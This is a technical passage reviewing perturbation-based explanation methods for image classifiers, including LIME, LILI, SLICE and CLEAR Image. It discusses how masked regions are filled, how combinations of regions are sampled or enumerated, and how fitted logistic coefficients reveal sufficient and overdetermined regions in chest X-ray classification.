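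Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 photographs of birds, outlined the bird with a segmentation network and replaced it in several ways. A classifier that had recognised 92.3 per cent of the originals still recognised 26.4 per cent after blurring, 13.3 per cent after greying, 8.9 per cent after inpainting and 4.4 per cent after random noise. It may have recognised some birds by their outline, which blur and grey leave visible, and others by the habitat. The low figure for noise doesn't necessarily make it the best replacement, since the test doesn't separate errors caused by the noise from errors caused by the bird's absence. When the researchers blurred 2,000 photographs completely, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32, against 0.001 for a guess.

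The choice of replacement can change a result considerably. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* applied the deletion test, where lower is better, to a small vision transformer on wafer maps. The score was 0.221 with zeros as the replacement and 0.693 with blur, partly because, according to the study, zeros remove the local evidence completely and blur only smooths it.

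Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested whether any common filling avoids both errors. They compared 11 fillings, including noise, single colours and shuffled pixels, on two kinds of network. They judged how much information each filling removed by how far it lowered the network's logits, and how odd the altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image, measured inside the network rather than in pixels. No filling did well on both measures, and those that removed more information also produced odder images. The networks confidently classified many images made only of filling, so a patch that looks empty to a person can carry information for the network.

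Their own filling is an image optimised to bring the activations in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. It gave a better trade-off, but making it requires access to the network's internals, so it can't be used on a vendor's black-box model.

Picard and colleagues also explain how inpainting can hide a region's importance. Suppose that a classifier identifies a husky by the snow around it. When a method removes the snow, the inpainting network fills the gap with more snow to match the edges, so the snow looks unimportant. When the method removes the dog, the network adds still more snow. The same could happen with fluid in the lung if the region covers only part of the pool, because the network would continue the part still visible. A contrast image can avoid this, since its generator does not have to continue the surroundings. If snow was associated with one class in the training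 images, a generator that translates between the classes may learn to change the snow too.

### The LILI study

The most detailed recent comparison of flat colour and inpainting comes from Lindl and colleagues. Their method, LILI, changes one step of LIME by filling the missing regions with LaMa, a fairly small inpainting network with 27 million parameters. It can also widen each region by a few pixels to hide remnants of the object at its border. They chose LaMa over newer diffusion models because LIME needs about a thousand filled images per explanation.

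Their motivating case is a photograph that the classifier labels "band-aid". LIME with its default filling did not put the band-aid first. The researchers then tried eight simple fillings:

- the average colour of the region, of the whole image or of the neighbouring regions
- black
- the median colour of the pixels, or of the regions, at the image's border
- the median of the neighbouring regions' average colours, and the median of all regions' average colours

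LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of the simple fillings, but LILI did. Lindl and colleagues give two reasons why simple fillings fail in general. The filling's colour may be close to that of the original region, or the region's outline may reveal what was there. Their evidence that the band-aid mattered is that the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels was strong in that area. This is a single photograph, chosen because LIME failed on it, so it shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

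To measure realism, the team used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The software runs two sets of images through a network, records 2,048 activations per image, and compares their means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

The first term is large when the two sets' average activations differ, and the second is large when the spread of their activations differs. One set held 10,000 real photographs and the other held five perturbed versions of each. The activations came from InceptionV3, which was also the classifier being explained, so the distance reflects how unusual the perturbed images are for that classifier.

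For the quality of the explanations, they used a saliency metric on 100 photographs. It cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring regions, enlarges it to full size and classifies it:

score = ln( max(a, 0.05) ) − ln(p)

Here a is the rectangle's share of the image and p is the probability of the class in the enlarged crop. A crop that covers a fifth of the image and reaches a probability of 0.9 scores −1.61 + 0.11 = −1.50. Smaller crops and higher probabilities both lower the score, and lower is better. The table gives the mean score for LILI and LIME-G at the best of four border widths, from 0 to 8 pixels.

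| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency metric (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
| Agreement between runs (1 is perfect) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7 to 9.2 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

The difference in FID is large but needs careful interpretation. LIME-G, which also uses inpainting, did worse than flat colours, so a weak inpainting network can make images less realistic than no inpainting. And since the perturbed images come from the same photographs as the reference set, a network that put every object back exactly would score close to zero. A low FID therefore shows that the images look natural to the classifier, but not that the original content is gone. In Lindl and colleagues' own example, LaMa rebuilt rose hips from remnants at the border.

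The gain in the saliency metric is 0.19, which is modest compared with the variation between photographs, as the middle half of LILI's scores spans about 1.1. The comparison also uses the border width that scored best on the same 100 photographs, though even the worst setting, at −1.69, beat LIME. Like the box test of Chang and colleagues, the metric rewards compact explanations and would penalise a correct one that pointed to a scattered background.

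LILI, which uses inpainting, gives less consistent explanations between runs than LIME. The researchers explained each of 100 photographs ten times with the same regions but different random perturbations, and compared the rankings of the top ten regions. They suspect this happens because LaMa fills a region differently depending on which other regions are missing, so the same region gets different content in different images. Widened regions also overlap their neighbours. A contrast image should not have this problem, because each region always receives the same replacement.

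### How CLEAR Image makes its contrast image

White and colleagues used a different GAN for each of their two datasets. A GAN has a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones, and training one improves the other. For the chest X-rays they used StarGAN v2, which translates an image into a chosen class, in a style normally taken from a reference image. They took the patient's own X-ray as the reference so that the healthy version would keep the original's general look.

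The training images came from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. White and colleagues kept one frontal image per patient, and only images showing either effusion alone or no findings. They removed by hand any images that were distorted, wrongly labelled, or badly obstructed by limbs or medical devices. This left 2,440 images, and they used about 80 per cent of these for training.

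StarGAN v2 alters pixels all over the image, so White and colleagues keep only the lung area of its output. A U-Net trained to outline lungs marks that area, and a Gaussian blur softens the border with the patient's original image. In their paper's running example, the classifier gave the original a probability of 1 for "pleural effusion" and the finished contrast image a probability of 0.

For their artificial images of circles, ellipses and other shapes, White and colleagues used DeScarGAN, whose training includes an identity loss that penalizes needless changes. When the generator receives a healthy image and has to produce a healthy image, any change counts as an error. They kept the default weights, which give this loss 50 times the weight of the loss for fooling the discriminator. They did not need a mask for these images. They trained on 4,000 images for 2,500 rounds and picked the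 best round by eye.

To check realism, they computed the FID between the healthy X-rays in the training set and four other sets:

- real healthy X-rays from the validation set
- effusion X-rays with generated healthy lungs
- effusion X-rays with blurred lungs
- effusion X-rays with black lungs

The images with generated lungs were closer to real healthy X-rays than those with blurred or black lungs. This is good evidence against using blur or black for the whole lung, but weaker evidence about the images the regression uses, which mix one to four healthy regions with diseased ones. Such a mixture may realistically resemble a patient with less fluid, but the check does not test this. The validation set was also small, about a tenth of the 2,440 images, and FID is unreliable on small samples.

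### Where a contrast image goes wrong

Swapping works only if the two images line up. A rib that sits a few pixels higher in the contrast image would appear broken at the edge of every swapped region that crosses it, and the classifier might respond to the break. A contrast image generated from the patient's own X-ray usually lines up well, but another person's X-ray usually does not.

Seams can appear even with perfect alignment. The blur softens the edge of the lung area, but not the borders between regions inside the lung. These borders are invisible where the original and contrast images are nearly identical, but a border through the middle of a pool of fluid cuts the fluid off at a sharp line that would not appear in a real chest. Drawing borders that follow the differences between the images, as CLEAR Image does, avoids most of these lines.

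Generators can also make unintended changes. Some are harmless, like the reshaped rib that the classifier ignores. A faint artefact that shifts the classifier's output towards "healthy" is worse, because the regression then attributes the artefact's effect to the region, and the problem again doesn't show up in the fidelity errors.

Training data is the practical obstacle. GAN training can be unstable, fail to converge, or collapse into producing a few similar images. White and colleagues list a shortage of data in specialised fields as one of the method's constraints. They expect the benefits to outweigh the effort even where data is scarce, but their results come from a dataset they had cleaned by hand. A hospital whose X-rays often show tubes and pacemakers would have a harder task.

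CLEAR Image does not need a generator when aligned scans of real people are available, as in brain imaging. Otherwise, White and colleagues suggest using black or blurred fillings and regions from LIME's algorithms. They expect CLEAR Image to match the classifier about as closely as LIME does in that case, with the advantage of reporting its errors. But without a contrast image, the scores would no longer explain why the classifier chose effusion rather than healthy.

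### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, have overtaken GANs in many kinds of image generation and are an obvious candidate for making contrast images. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier steps in this direction. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) edited images with a text-to-image model to explain black-box classifiers, and Sobieski and colleagues (2024) confined such edits to a chosen region. Confining the edits would address the unintended changes for which CLEAR Image needs a lung mask.

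Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model, to examine a detector of harbour seals in drone photographs. Although it is a detector rather than a classifier, the swaps are of the same kind. They took 44 photographs with confident detections and replaced the seals with ice or water (inpainting). The detector then found no seals in 36 of them. They also tried replacing the seals with boats, which is close to taking a region from a contrast class. Only 20 attempts gave a plausible boat, and the detector still reported a seal in 10 of those.

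This could mean that the detector confuses boats with seals, as the researchers suggest, or that the generated boats kept something of the seals' shape. Of two boats that looked alike, one produced no detection and the other produced one with a confidence of 0.45. It is therefore necessary to check that the classifier assigns a contrast image to the contrast class, and one image per explanation may be too few.

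Generation time is less of an obstacle for CLEAR Image than for LIME. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite five days on one high-end graphics processor for 50,000 images, or about 9 seconds each. At that rate, inpainting a thousand separate images for one LIME explanation would take about two and a half hours. CLEAR Image needs only one generated image, because it makes all its perturbed images by combining that image with the original. Even ten contrast images per X-ray would take only a minute and a half.

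## Which combinations of regions are replaced

The simplest test replaces one region at a time with the matching region of the healthy contrast image and runs the classifier after each swap. On the main X-ray example from White and colleagues, this test misses two regions that matter. Replacing region 4 or region 11 alone leaves the probability of "pleural effusion" at 1, so the test scores both regions at zero. Replacing both lowers the probability to 0.43, and the classifier then labels the image "healthy".

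Saturation is one likely reason. In the earlier example of three regions that each add 4.6 to the logit, the first swap lowers the probability by only 0.01 and the second lowers it by 0.49, whichever region is swapped first.

A classification can also depend on an image having at least one of several features. White and colleagues labelled an artificial image "diseased" if it had a square in the large ellipse and also either a triangle or a thin-lined small ellipse. Suppose that a classifier has learned this rule and an image has all three features. Removing only the triangle or only the thin-lined ellipse would not change the prediction, because the other would still satisfy the rule. Swapping one region at a time would therefore identify only the square as important.

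Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, raise a related objection to rankings in general. A region may matter only because another region is present, and a ranked list can't express that dependence. Detecting it requires changing several regions at once.

### Every combination of one to four regions

CLEAR Image swaps regions in every combination of one, two, three and four, and each resulting image becomes a row of the regression table. These are three of the rows for the X-ray above, with 1 for original content and 0 for the healthy twin:

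| Regions swapped | Region 4 | Region 11 | Each other region | Probability of effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |

With 15 regions, the full table has 1,940 rows. Each region is swapped (coded 0) in 470 of them, so the logistic regression is fitted to many different combinations that include that swap. About 70 per cent of the rows have four swapped regions, because there are more ways to choose four regions than one, two or three.

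Users can change the limit of four replaced regions. White and colleagues chose it because counterfactuals with five or more regions added little to the explanation. The limit keeps every perturbed image fairly close to the patient's own X-ray, which is good for realism but can leave out images with few original regions. With 15 regions, each image in the table retains at least 11 original ones. A region is sufficient if placing it alone into the healthy image brings back the prediction "pleural effusion", but the table contains no such image. For larger splits, calling a region sufficient therefore means extrapolating the equation well beyond the images used to fit it. This problem disappears with five regions, since swapping four leaves exactly one.

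In the 2021 preprint, White and colleagues added images with randomly chosen swaps to the table, with the number of samples set to 1,000. If necessary, they then used a simple genetic algorithm (a search that forms new combinations from promising ones) to produce more images near the boundary between the two classes. The journal version builds the table from the listed combinations alone. This is simpler and removes a source of randomness, but it leaves out the images with many swapped regions.

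### Counterfactual images and their sizes

Some of the perturbed images are counterfactual images, which the classifier assigns to a different class than the original and would assign to the original class again if any one swapped region were restored. This second requirement, the minimality condition, excludes irrelevant regions. Swapping regions 4 and 11 of the X-ray meets it, because the class changes from "pleural effusion" to "healthy" only when both are swapped. If an irrelevant region were swapped too, the image would still be classified as "healthy", but restoring that region would not change the class back, so the larger set fails the condition. In the artificial image with all three features, swapping the square gives one counterfactual image, and swapping the triangle and the thin ellipse together gives another. Swapping the square and the triangle does not, because swapping the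 square alone is enough to change the class.

Vermeire and Martens use a slightly stricter condition, under which no smaller subset of the swapped regions may change the class. The two conditions can give different results when a region has a negative score. Suppose swapping region A alone flips the class, also swapping either B or C reverses the flip, and swapping all three flips the class again. The set of three meets the condition of White and colleagues but not the stricter one.

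An image can have several counterfactuals. On the main X-ray, swapping region 11 together with either region 3 or region 4 flips the class. The example in the preprint needs four swaps (regions 4, 9, 11 and 12), which lower the probability to 0.09.

The table shows the counterfactual sizes for the chest X-rays, which are the numbers of swaps needed to flip the class, and therefore how often one swap was not enough. It also gives the number of classifier runs needed to search all combinations up to each size with 15 regions.

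| Swaps needed | Share of X-rays | Runs with 15 regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 15 |
| 2 | 30% | 120 |
| 3 | 24% | 575 |
| 4 | 24% | 1,940 |
| More than 4, or no flip | 5% | |

A search that stopped at single swaps would have found no counterfactual for 83 per cent of the X-rays. Some single swaps will still be informative because they lower the probability without flipping the class. But if swapping one region alone changes nothing, the classifier may still use that region.

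The shares also depend on how the image is split into regions. CLEAR Image enlarges regions to try to find one whose replacement alone changes the class, so a finer split would probably have needed more swaps. The number of swaps depends on the X-ray, the classifier and the regions, so doctors should not read it as a measure of how much fluid there is.

### How many classifier runs the full listing takes

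For n regions, the number of perturbed images is

N = n + C(n, 2) + C(n, 3) + C(n, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of n. For 15 regions this is 15 + 105 + 455 + 1,365 = 1,940. The last term grows roughly with the fourth power of n:

| Regions | Perturbed images |
|---|---|
| 10 | 385 |
| 15 | 1,940 |
| 20 | 6,195 |
| 50 | 251,175 |
| 116 | 7,420,491 |

Listing the combinations is practical only because CLEAR Image keeps the number of regions small. In the preprint's settings for the X-rays, the Felzenszwalb step may produce between 4 and 10 regions, in addition to those from the large differences. On a desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card, a complete explanation took an average of 38 seconds per X-ray and 20 seconds per artificial image. If 38 seconds corresponds to about 1,940 images, the computer handles about 50 images per second. At that rate,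 a brain atlas with 116 areas would need about 40 hours per patient.

White, Saranti and colleagues (2023) used such an atlas in *Predicting recovery following stroke* and explained 100 predictions. At that rate, this would have taken more than five months, so they instead created more than 1,000 perturbed images per explanation. Testing each area alone and each pair would take 6,786 images, so a sample of about a thousand leaves most pairs untested. The coefficients can still be useful because the regression pools evidence across many combinations, but the sample could easily miss a counterfactual that depends on one particular set of three or four areas.

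A guided search can also reduce the number of classifier runs. Vermeire and Martens' method, SEDC, first removes each region on its own. If no single removal changes the class, it takes the set whose removal lowered the class score most, tries adding each remaining region to it, and repeats. With 116 regions, finding a counterfactual of four takes as few as 116 + 115 + 114 + 113 = 458 runs. If the classifier is nonlinear, removing only some of the regions in that set may be enough to change the class, so SEDC can also check all the smaller subsets. A set of four has only 14, not counting the empty set.

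SEDC gives less information than CLEAR Image because it returns a set of regions without an importance score for each. Its search may also start with the wrong region. If regions 4 and 11 change the classifier's score only when removed together, the search will start with another region that has a small effect on its own.

### Random on/off sampling

When there are many regions, most methods draw combinations at random. In the standard version, which LIME uses for images, the software keeps each region in each image with probability one half, independently of the others. The user chooses how many images to draw, so the number of classifier runs no longer depends on the number of regions. The sample can also include images with most regions replaced, which the listing leaves out. The number of runs is still large when each image is made of many tiles. For scanned tissue slides, Innani and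 colleagues put it at thousands per slide for such random-mask methods.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, examined which images the coin tosses produce. The probability that exactly i of k regions stay is

P(i) = C(k, i) / 2^k

If each region is replaced independently with probability one half, the number replaced is usually close to half the total. With 15 regions, about 6 per cent of the images have four or fewer regions replaced. With 50 regions, the share is about one in 4.5 billion, so a sample of 1,000 images will almost certainly contain none. LIME gives extra weight to images close to the original, but this can't help if the sample has no such images.

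Removing half the picture often destroys the classification, whichever half remains. Rashid and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 samples on a photograph of a hyena, which the classifier recognised with a probability of 99.46 per cent. With 50 regions, the probabilities varied enough for LIME to pick out some regions as important. As the number of regions rose towards 200, the range of probabilities narrowed and the importance scores became small and nearly uniform. Hardly any of the sampled images then showed which regions the classifier relied on.

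The remedy draws a different keep-probability between 0 and 1 for each image, which makes every number of kept regions equally likely. The method then reweights the images to correct for this. On 150 photographs, with ten runs of 1,000 samples each, the classifier's probabilities covered a much wider range and the fitted equation reproduced them better on average. The scores also differed more from region to region, but this is weaker evidence because noise also makes scores differ. Where plain sampling already gave a good spread of probabilities, both versions produced similar explanations.

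### Repeatability

Random sampling also means that two runs on the same image use different data. According to *Green LIME* (2025), instability is the most frequent criticism of LIME, and it results from the random draw unless the user fixes the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. A fixed seed gives the same ranking every time but does not make it more accurate. Another seed might put a different region first, which a user who always keeps the same seed would not see.

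Drawing more images helps, though not always enough. *GLIME* (2023) shows a photograph on which LIME's explanations still differed notably between two seeds at 16,384 samples. In the document experiments of Telnoff and colleagues, which used 100 to 8,000 images per explanation, the agreement between runs fell as the grid around the text blocks became finer:

| Grid around the text blocks | Agreement between runs |
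|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 × 10 | 0.69 |
| 30 × 10 | 0.62 |

Several methods try to repair this. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to work out how many samples a stable explanation needs. Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, went further and looked at what changes between runs. They ran LIME 20 times on each of 100 photographs with two networks, and found regions that supported the class in one run and counted against it in another. They combined this with changes in rank into one score:

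consistency = (1 − sign-flip entropy) × rank similarity

The sign-flip entropy is 0 for a region that always has the same sign and 1 for one that is positive half the time. The rank similarity is 1 if all runs rank the regions in the same order, and it gives most weight to the top ranks.

Unlike LIME, SLICE refits the equation 10,000 times on resampled data and drops regions whose coefficient changes sign. It also blurs regions instead of blacking them out, using the blur strength at which the linear equation fits best. According to the supplement to *SLICE* (2024), the median gain in consistency over LIME was between 0.60 and 0.76, depending on the network and the photographs. Since the score can't exceed 1, LIME must have scored 0.4 or less on at least half of the images. Lindl and colleagues found LIME much more consistent, but they compared only the order of the top ten regions and replaced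 regions with average colours.

Most of SLICE's gain comes from the blur. Blurring without dropping regions came within 0.01 to 0.22 of the full method, while dropping regions without blurring fell short by more than 0.5. This makes the gain less impressive, because a light blur barely changes the probability. Results therefore vary less between runs, but the blur may also leave in place the content whose importance the user wants to measure. SLICE is also slower than LIME, taking 89 seconds per image instead of 19 on one network and 45 instead of 12 on the other.

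Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, repeated the SLICE experiments and added a third collection of photographs. They confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME but disputed that it describes the classifier better. LIME's top regions often overlapped more with the outlines of the objects, although this only shows agreement with people about where the objects are. They also propose GRID-LIME, which uses a regular grid and is more stable than LIME with little extra computation. The plain grid was also highly repeatable in the document experiments.

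Listing every combination avoids sampling error. With the same split, the same contrast image and a deterministic classifier, CLEAR Image produces the same table every time. This is an advantage over LIME for up to about 20 regions, but it was lost in the stroke study, which moved to 116. Listing every combination also does not prevent errors caused by a poor split or a faulty contrast image, which will be the same on every run.

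### Recording the probability or the logit

The last column of the table could hold the logit instead of the probability. In the saturated X-ray with three equal regions, a single swap lowers the probability by only 0.01 but lowers the logit from 9.2 to 4.6, so with logits, three single swaps would reveal all three regions. Logits would not help with the triangle and the thin ellipse if the classifier treats either one as sufficient, because swapping only one would leave the logit unchanged too. That case requires swapping both together.

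LIME usually fits its linear equation to the probabilities, so its weights are affected by how probabilities flatten near 0 and 1. CLEAR Image also records probabilities, but its logistic equation allows the same swap to change the probability a little in one row and a lot in another.

Storing logits directly causes two problems. A probability of exactly 1 has an infinite logit, so the software has to cap the probability. A cap of 0.9999 gives a logit of 9.2 and a cap of 0.999999 gives 13.8, and this choice affects the scores of every region. Logits also magnify changes that nobody would act on, since a fall from 0.9999 to 0.99 counts about as much as a fall from 0.99 to 0.5.

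If a black-box product prints probabilities to two decimals, every probability from 0.995 upwards appears as 1.00, so logits of 5.3 and 11.5 look the same. When the classifier is confident about an X-ray, swapping one region will then often leave the printed probability unchanged, and the user has to swap several regions together to learn anything about them.

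## Fitting the logistic regression and reading its coefficients

CLEAR Image condenses its table of perturbed images into a single equation:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₙzₙ)))

Here p is the estimated probability of "pleural effusion", and each z is a region's entry in the table, 1 for original content and 0 for a replacement. The sum b₀ + b₁z₁ + … is the logit of p. When every z is 0, the image is the contrast image, so the intercept b₀ is its estimated logit. Each region's coefficient is how much restoring its original content adds to the logit.

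### The loss and the weights

Textbook logistic regression predicts yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered. In this table the outcome is a probability, such as 0.43, but the usual loss works for probabilities too:

loss = −Σ wⱼ · [ yⱼ ln(pⱼ) + (1 − yⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ) ]

The sum runs over the rows. For row j, yⱼ is the classifier's probability, pⱼ is the equation's estimate and wⱼ is the row's weight. Each row's loss is lowest when the two probabilities are equal. If the classifier returned 0.43, the loss is 0.68 for an estimate of 0.43 and 2.63 for an estimate of 0.99, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply.

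White and colleagues give the counterfactual images a high weight, so that they act as soft constraints on the fit. Their preprint lists a weight of 200. If ordinary rows have a weight of 1, ten counterfactual images count as much as 2,000 ordinary rows, which is more than all the other rows in the table for 15 regions. The high weight makes sense because the user most wants to know where the classification flips, and many of the other rows have probabilities near 1 and add little information. However, it also lets a handful of rows strongly influence the whole equation. If one counterfactual image flipped the class because of a visible seam, the high weight would push the regression to reproduce the effect of the seam.

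### Which regions enter the equation

CLEAR Image selects regions by stepwise regression, which adds or drops one term at a time and keeps the change if a score improves. The score here is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

where k is the number of coefficients and L is the likelihood, a measure of how well the equation fits. Lower is better, so a new region earns its place only if it raises ln(L) by more than 1. The X-ray settings also limit the equation to six terms. With 15 regions, at least nine therefore get no coefficient, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding that they don't matter.

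Statisticians distrust stepwise selection because it picks terms and estimates their coefficients on the same data, so a term selected partly by chance can get a coefficient that is too large. This matters less here because the classifier is deterministic and the list of combinations is complete, so there is no sampling error. But the selection criterion was designed for noisy samples. In a table without noise, where some rows may count 200 times, almost any region with a small real effect can pass the test, so the limit of six probably excludes more regions than the criterion does.

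Leaving out a region also changes the scores of those that remain. Suppose the true equation is −6 + 4z₁ + 8z₂ and the table contains all four combinations equally often. If region 1 is left out, the best coefficient for region 2 falls from 8 to about 5.5, because it is now fitted to an average over images with and without region 1. This happens in logistic regression even when the two regions vary independently. The size of a score therefore depends on how many regions the user allows.

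### What a coefficient means

Restoring region i multiplies the odds of the class by exp(bᵢ) if the other regions stay the same. A coefficient of 4.6 multiplies the odds by about 100, and a coefficient of 0 leaves them unchanged. The change in probability depends on the starting probability, as in the earlier example of three equal regions.

Scores are comparable within one explanation but not between patients, because each X-ray has its own fitted equation.

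Coefficients can also be negative. With a coefficient of −1.5, restoring the region would lower a probability of 0.43 to 0.14. This can happen if the classifier scores the patient's own tissue as healthier than the generated version, perhaps because the generator left a faint artefact there. It can also happen if the equation has the wrong form and a negative term compensates for an error elsewhere. White and colleagues count negative scores as an advantage over Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that keeps only positive influences, and they are one if the user checks the underlying rows before believing them.

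### Sufficient regions and overdetermination

The equation can also show whether a region is sufficient. White and colleagues set the threshold at a probability of 0.99, which corresponds to a logit of 4.6. They work through an X-ray whose equation has an intercept of −4.9 and a coefficient of 11.7 for region 9:

| Image | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy contrast image | −4.9 | 0.007 |
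| Contrast image with region 9 from the patient | −4.9 + 11.7 = 6.8 | 0.999 |
| Threshold for a sufficient region | 4.6 | 0.99 |

Region 9 is sufficient according to the equation. Region 11 also takes the sum above 4.6, so its coefficient must be more than 9.5. An image with two or more sufficient regions is overdetermined. White and colleagues give the philosophical example of two vandals who shatter a window at the same moment, each with a rock that would have been enough. They chose a threshold as high as 0.99 because philosophers usually require all the sufficient causes to have nearly the same effect. Users can change the threshold.

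The prediction for this X-ray is hard to flip because it is overdetermined. The classifier should still report effusion as long as region 9 or region 11 keeps its fluid, so both must be replaced. The smallest flip the preprint lists for this image replaces regions 4, 9, 11 and 12. The equation then gives a probability of 0.08, a logit of −2.4, so the remaining regions together still add about 2.5 to the intercept.

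White and colleagues found overdetermination in 17 per cent of the chest X-rays. One swap was enough to flip the class in the same percentage, but the two groups should not overlap. If swapping one region makes the image healthy, no other region can be sufficient, at least when the equation has no large negative coefficients. The overdetermination figure also depends on the split and the threshold, and it counts only single regions, so it leaves out X-rays in which two separate pairs of regions are each sufficient.

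White and colleagues add that either region guarantees the high probability whatever happens to the others. This is true only if the other coefficients are positive or only slightly negative. Region 9 puts the logit 2.2 above the threshold, so a region with a coefficient of −3 would lower the logit to 3.8 and the probability to 0.98.

The equation can also reveal a region that is necessary but insufficient, as the square is in the artificial images. White and colleagues report that the fitted equation for an image with a square, a triangle and a thin-lined ellipse showed this. Here is one set of coefficients that does so:

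logit = −23 + 18.4 · square + 9.2 · triangle + 9.2 · ellipse

The square alone gives log-odds of −4.6, or a probability of 0.01, and so do the triangle and ellipse together. The square with either of the other shapes gives 4.6, or 0.99. The square is not sufficient, but no combination without it reaches the threshold.

### Why a linear surrogate can't represent this

LIME's surrogate is a straight-line equation for the probability. Suppose that regions 1 and 2 are each sufficient and that the equation is p = a + k₁z₁ + k₂z₂. Three conditions have to hold:

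- Region 1 alone gives at least 0.99: a + k₁ ≥ 0.99
- Region 2 alone gives at least 0.99: a + k₂ ≥ 0.99
- Both together give at most 1: a + k₁ + k₂ ≤ 1

Adding the first two conditions gives 2a + k₁ + k₂ ≥ 1.98, and subtracting the third leaves a ≥ 0.98. The equation would then give the healthy contrast image a probability of at least 0.98, while the classifier gives it about 0. White and colleagues make the argument for an equation without an intercept, where k₁ + k₂ would have to be at least 1.98. The version above shows that adding an intercept does not remove the contradiction.

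The table compares the best fits when all four combinations count equally:

| Original regions present | Classifier | Linear fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Region 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Region 2 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.99 | 1.24 | 1.00 |

The linear equation is wrong by about 0.25 in every row, and one of its probabilities exceeds 1. The logistic equation is close, but its 0.98 is just below the threshold, so CLEAR Image would miss this case. If the classifier returned 0.999 instead of 0.99 and 0.001 instead of 0.01, the logistic equation would give 0.998, which is above the threshold.

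The linear fit still ranks the two regions equally and gives both a positive score, so someone who only wants to know which regions matter loses little by using it. But the linear equation can't show that either region alone would have been enough.

### Other ways to find sufficient regions

White and colleagues conclude that LIME and Kernel SHAP cannot identify overdetermination. This is true of their equations, but a user who has a contrast image can test for it by placing each region of the original alone into the contrast image. For 15 regions, this takes 15 classifier runs, or less than half a second at the speed estimated earlier. Each run measures the probability directly, without a surrogate.

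Kernel SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) also fits a weighted linear regression. It gives each region its Shapley value, which is the region's average contribution over all the orders in which the regions could be added. The software can run on the logit scale, where sums can exceed 1, so the proof above no longer applies. But the scores still don't show whether one region is sufficient. In the example, the logit is −4.6 with neither region and 4.6 with either or both. Shapley values must add up to the total difference of 9.2, so each region gets 4.6. Adding one of them to −4.6 gives 0, or a probability of 0.5, although the classifier returns 0.99 with either region alone. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* makes the more general point that Shapley values don't directly measure the effect of changing a feature.

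Other methods look for sufficient sets without fitting an equation. One is sufficient input subsets, which Brandon Carter and colleagues presented in 2019. It removes features one by one for as long as the classifier's confidence stays above a threshold. The remaining features form a small sufficient set, and repeating the search on the discarded features can find others. Sufficient input subsets could therefore arguably identify overdetermination before CLEAR Image, which White and colleagues believed was the first method able to do so.

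*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) defines an explanation as a smallest set of pixels that keeps the original top class when a masking colour covers everything else. Its tool, MultEx, ranks pixels by "responsibility", which is 1/k if the smallest set of changes that flips the class and includes the pixel has k members. It then builds several sufficient sets from the ranking. The exact calculation is intractable, so the tool approximates it.

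In one of their examples, a network labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two sufficient patches overlapped the racket, but a third showed part of the player's shorts and gave the class a slightly higher probability (0.25 against about 0.23). A method that reported only one explanation could have missed this error. This kind of sufficiency is also much weaker than CLEAR Image's, which requires a probability of 0.99, whereas with a thousand classes 0.25 can be enough for first place. The masking colour also again produces images unlike the training data.

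Responsibility and logistic coefficients measure different things. If no smaller set of regions flips the classification of the X-ray above, regions 4, 9, 11 and 12 each have a responsibility of 1/4. But under the logistic equation, regions 9 and 11 are sufficient and regions 4 and 12 are not.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a related tool, Rex, which finds a single small sufficient set. In the paper's tests, Rex was the most efficient black-box tool and produced the smallest explanations. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) builds on the same definition and adds "complete" explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary and contain nothing superfluous. By 2026, CLEAR Image was no longer the only method that could find several sufficient regions. Its remaining advantage is that the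 equation it uses to find them also gives each region a score.

### Sufficiency that the classifier never confirmed

CLEAR Image does not run the direct test described above. In the preprint's pseudocode, the step that finds counterfactual images takes the classifier as input, but the step that finds overdetermination takes only the fitted equation. The table can't replace the test, because it usually has no images with a single original region.

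The random replacements in the preprint would rarely produce single-region images. If the software kept each of 15 regions with probability one half, a particular single-region image would have about a 3 per cent chance of appearing among 1,000 random images.

The regression equation can indicate that a region is sufficient when it isn't, without any warning. Suppose a classifier reports effusion when it finds fluid in region 9 or region 11 and haze in at least two of six other regions. Replacing four regions always leaves at least two with haze, so every row of the table is consistent with the simpler rule "region 9 or region 11". The regression fits that rule, and CLEAR Image lists both regions as sufficient. But if either region were placed alone into the healthy image, the haze would be missing and the classifier would return "healthy".

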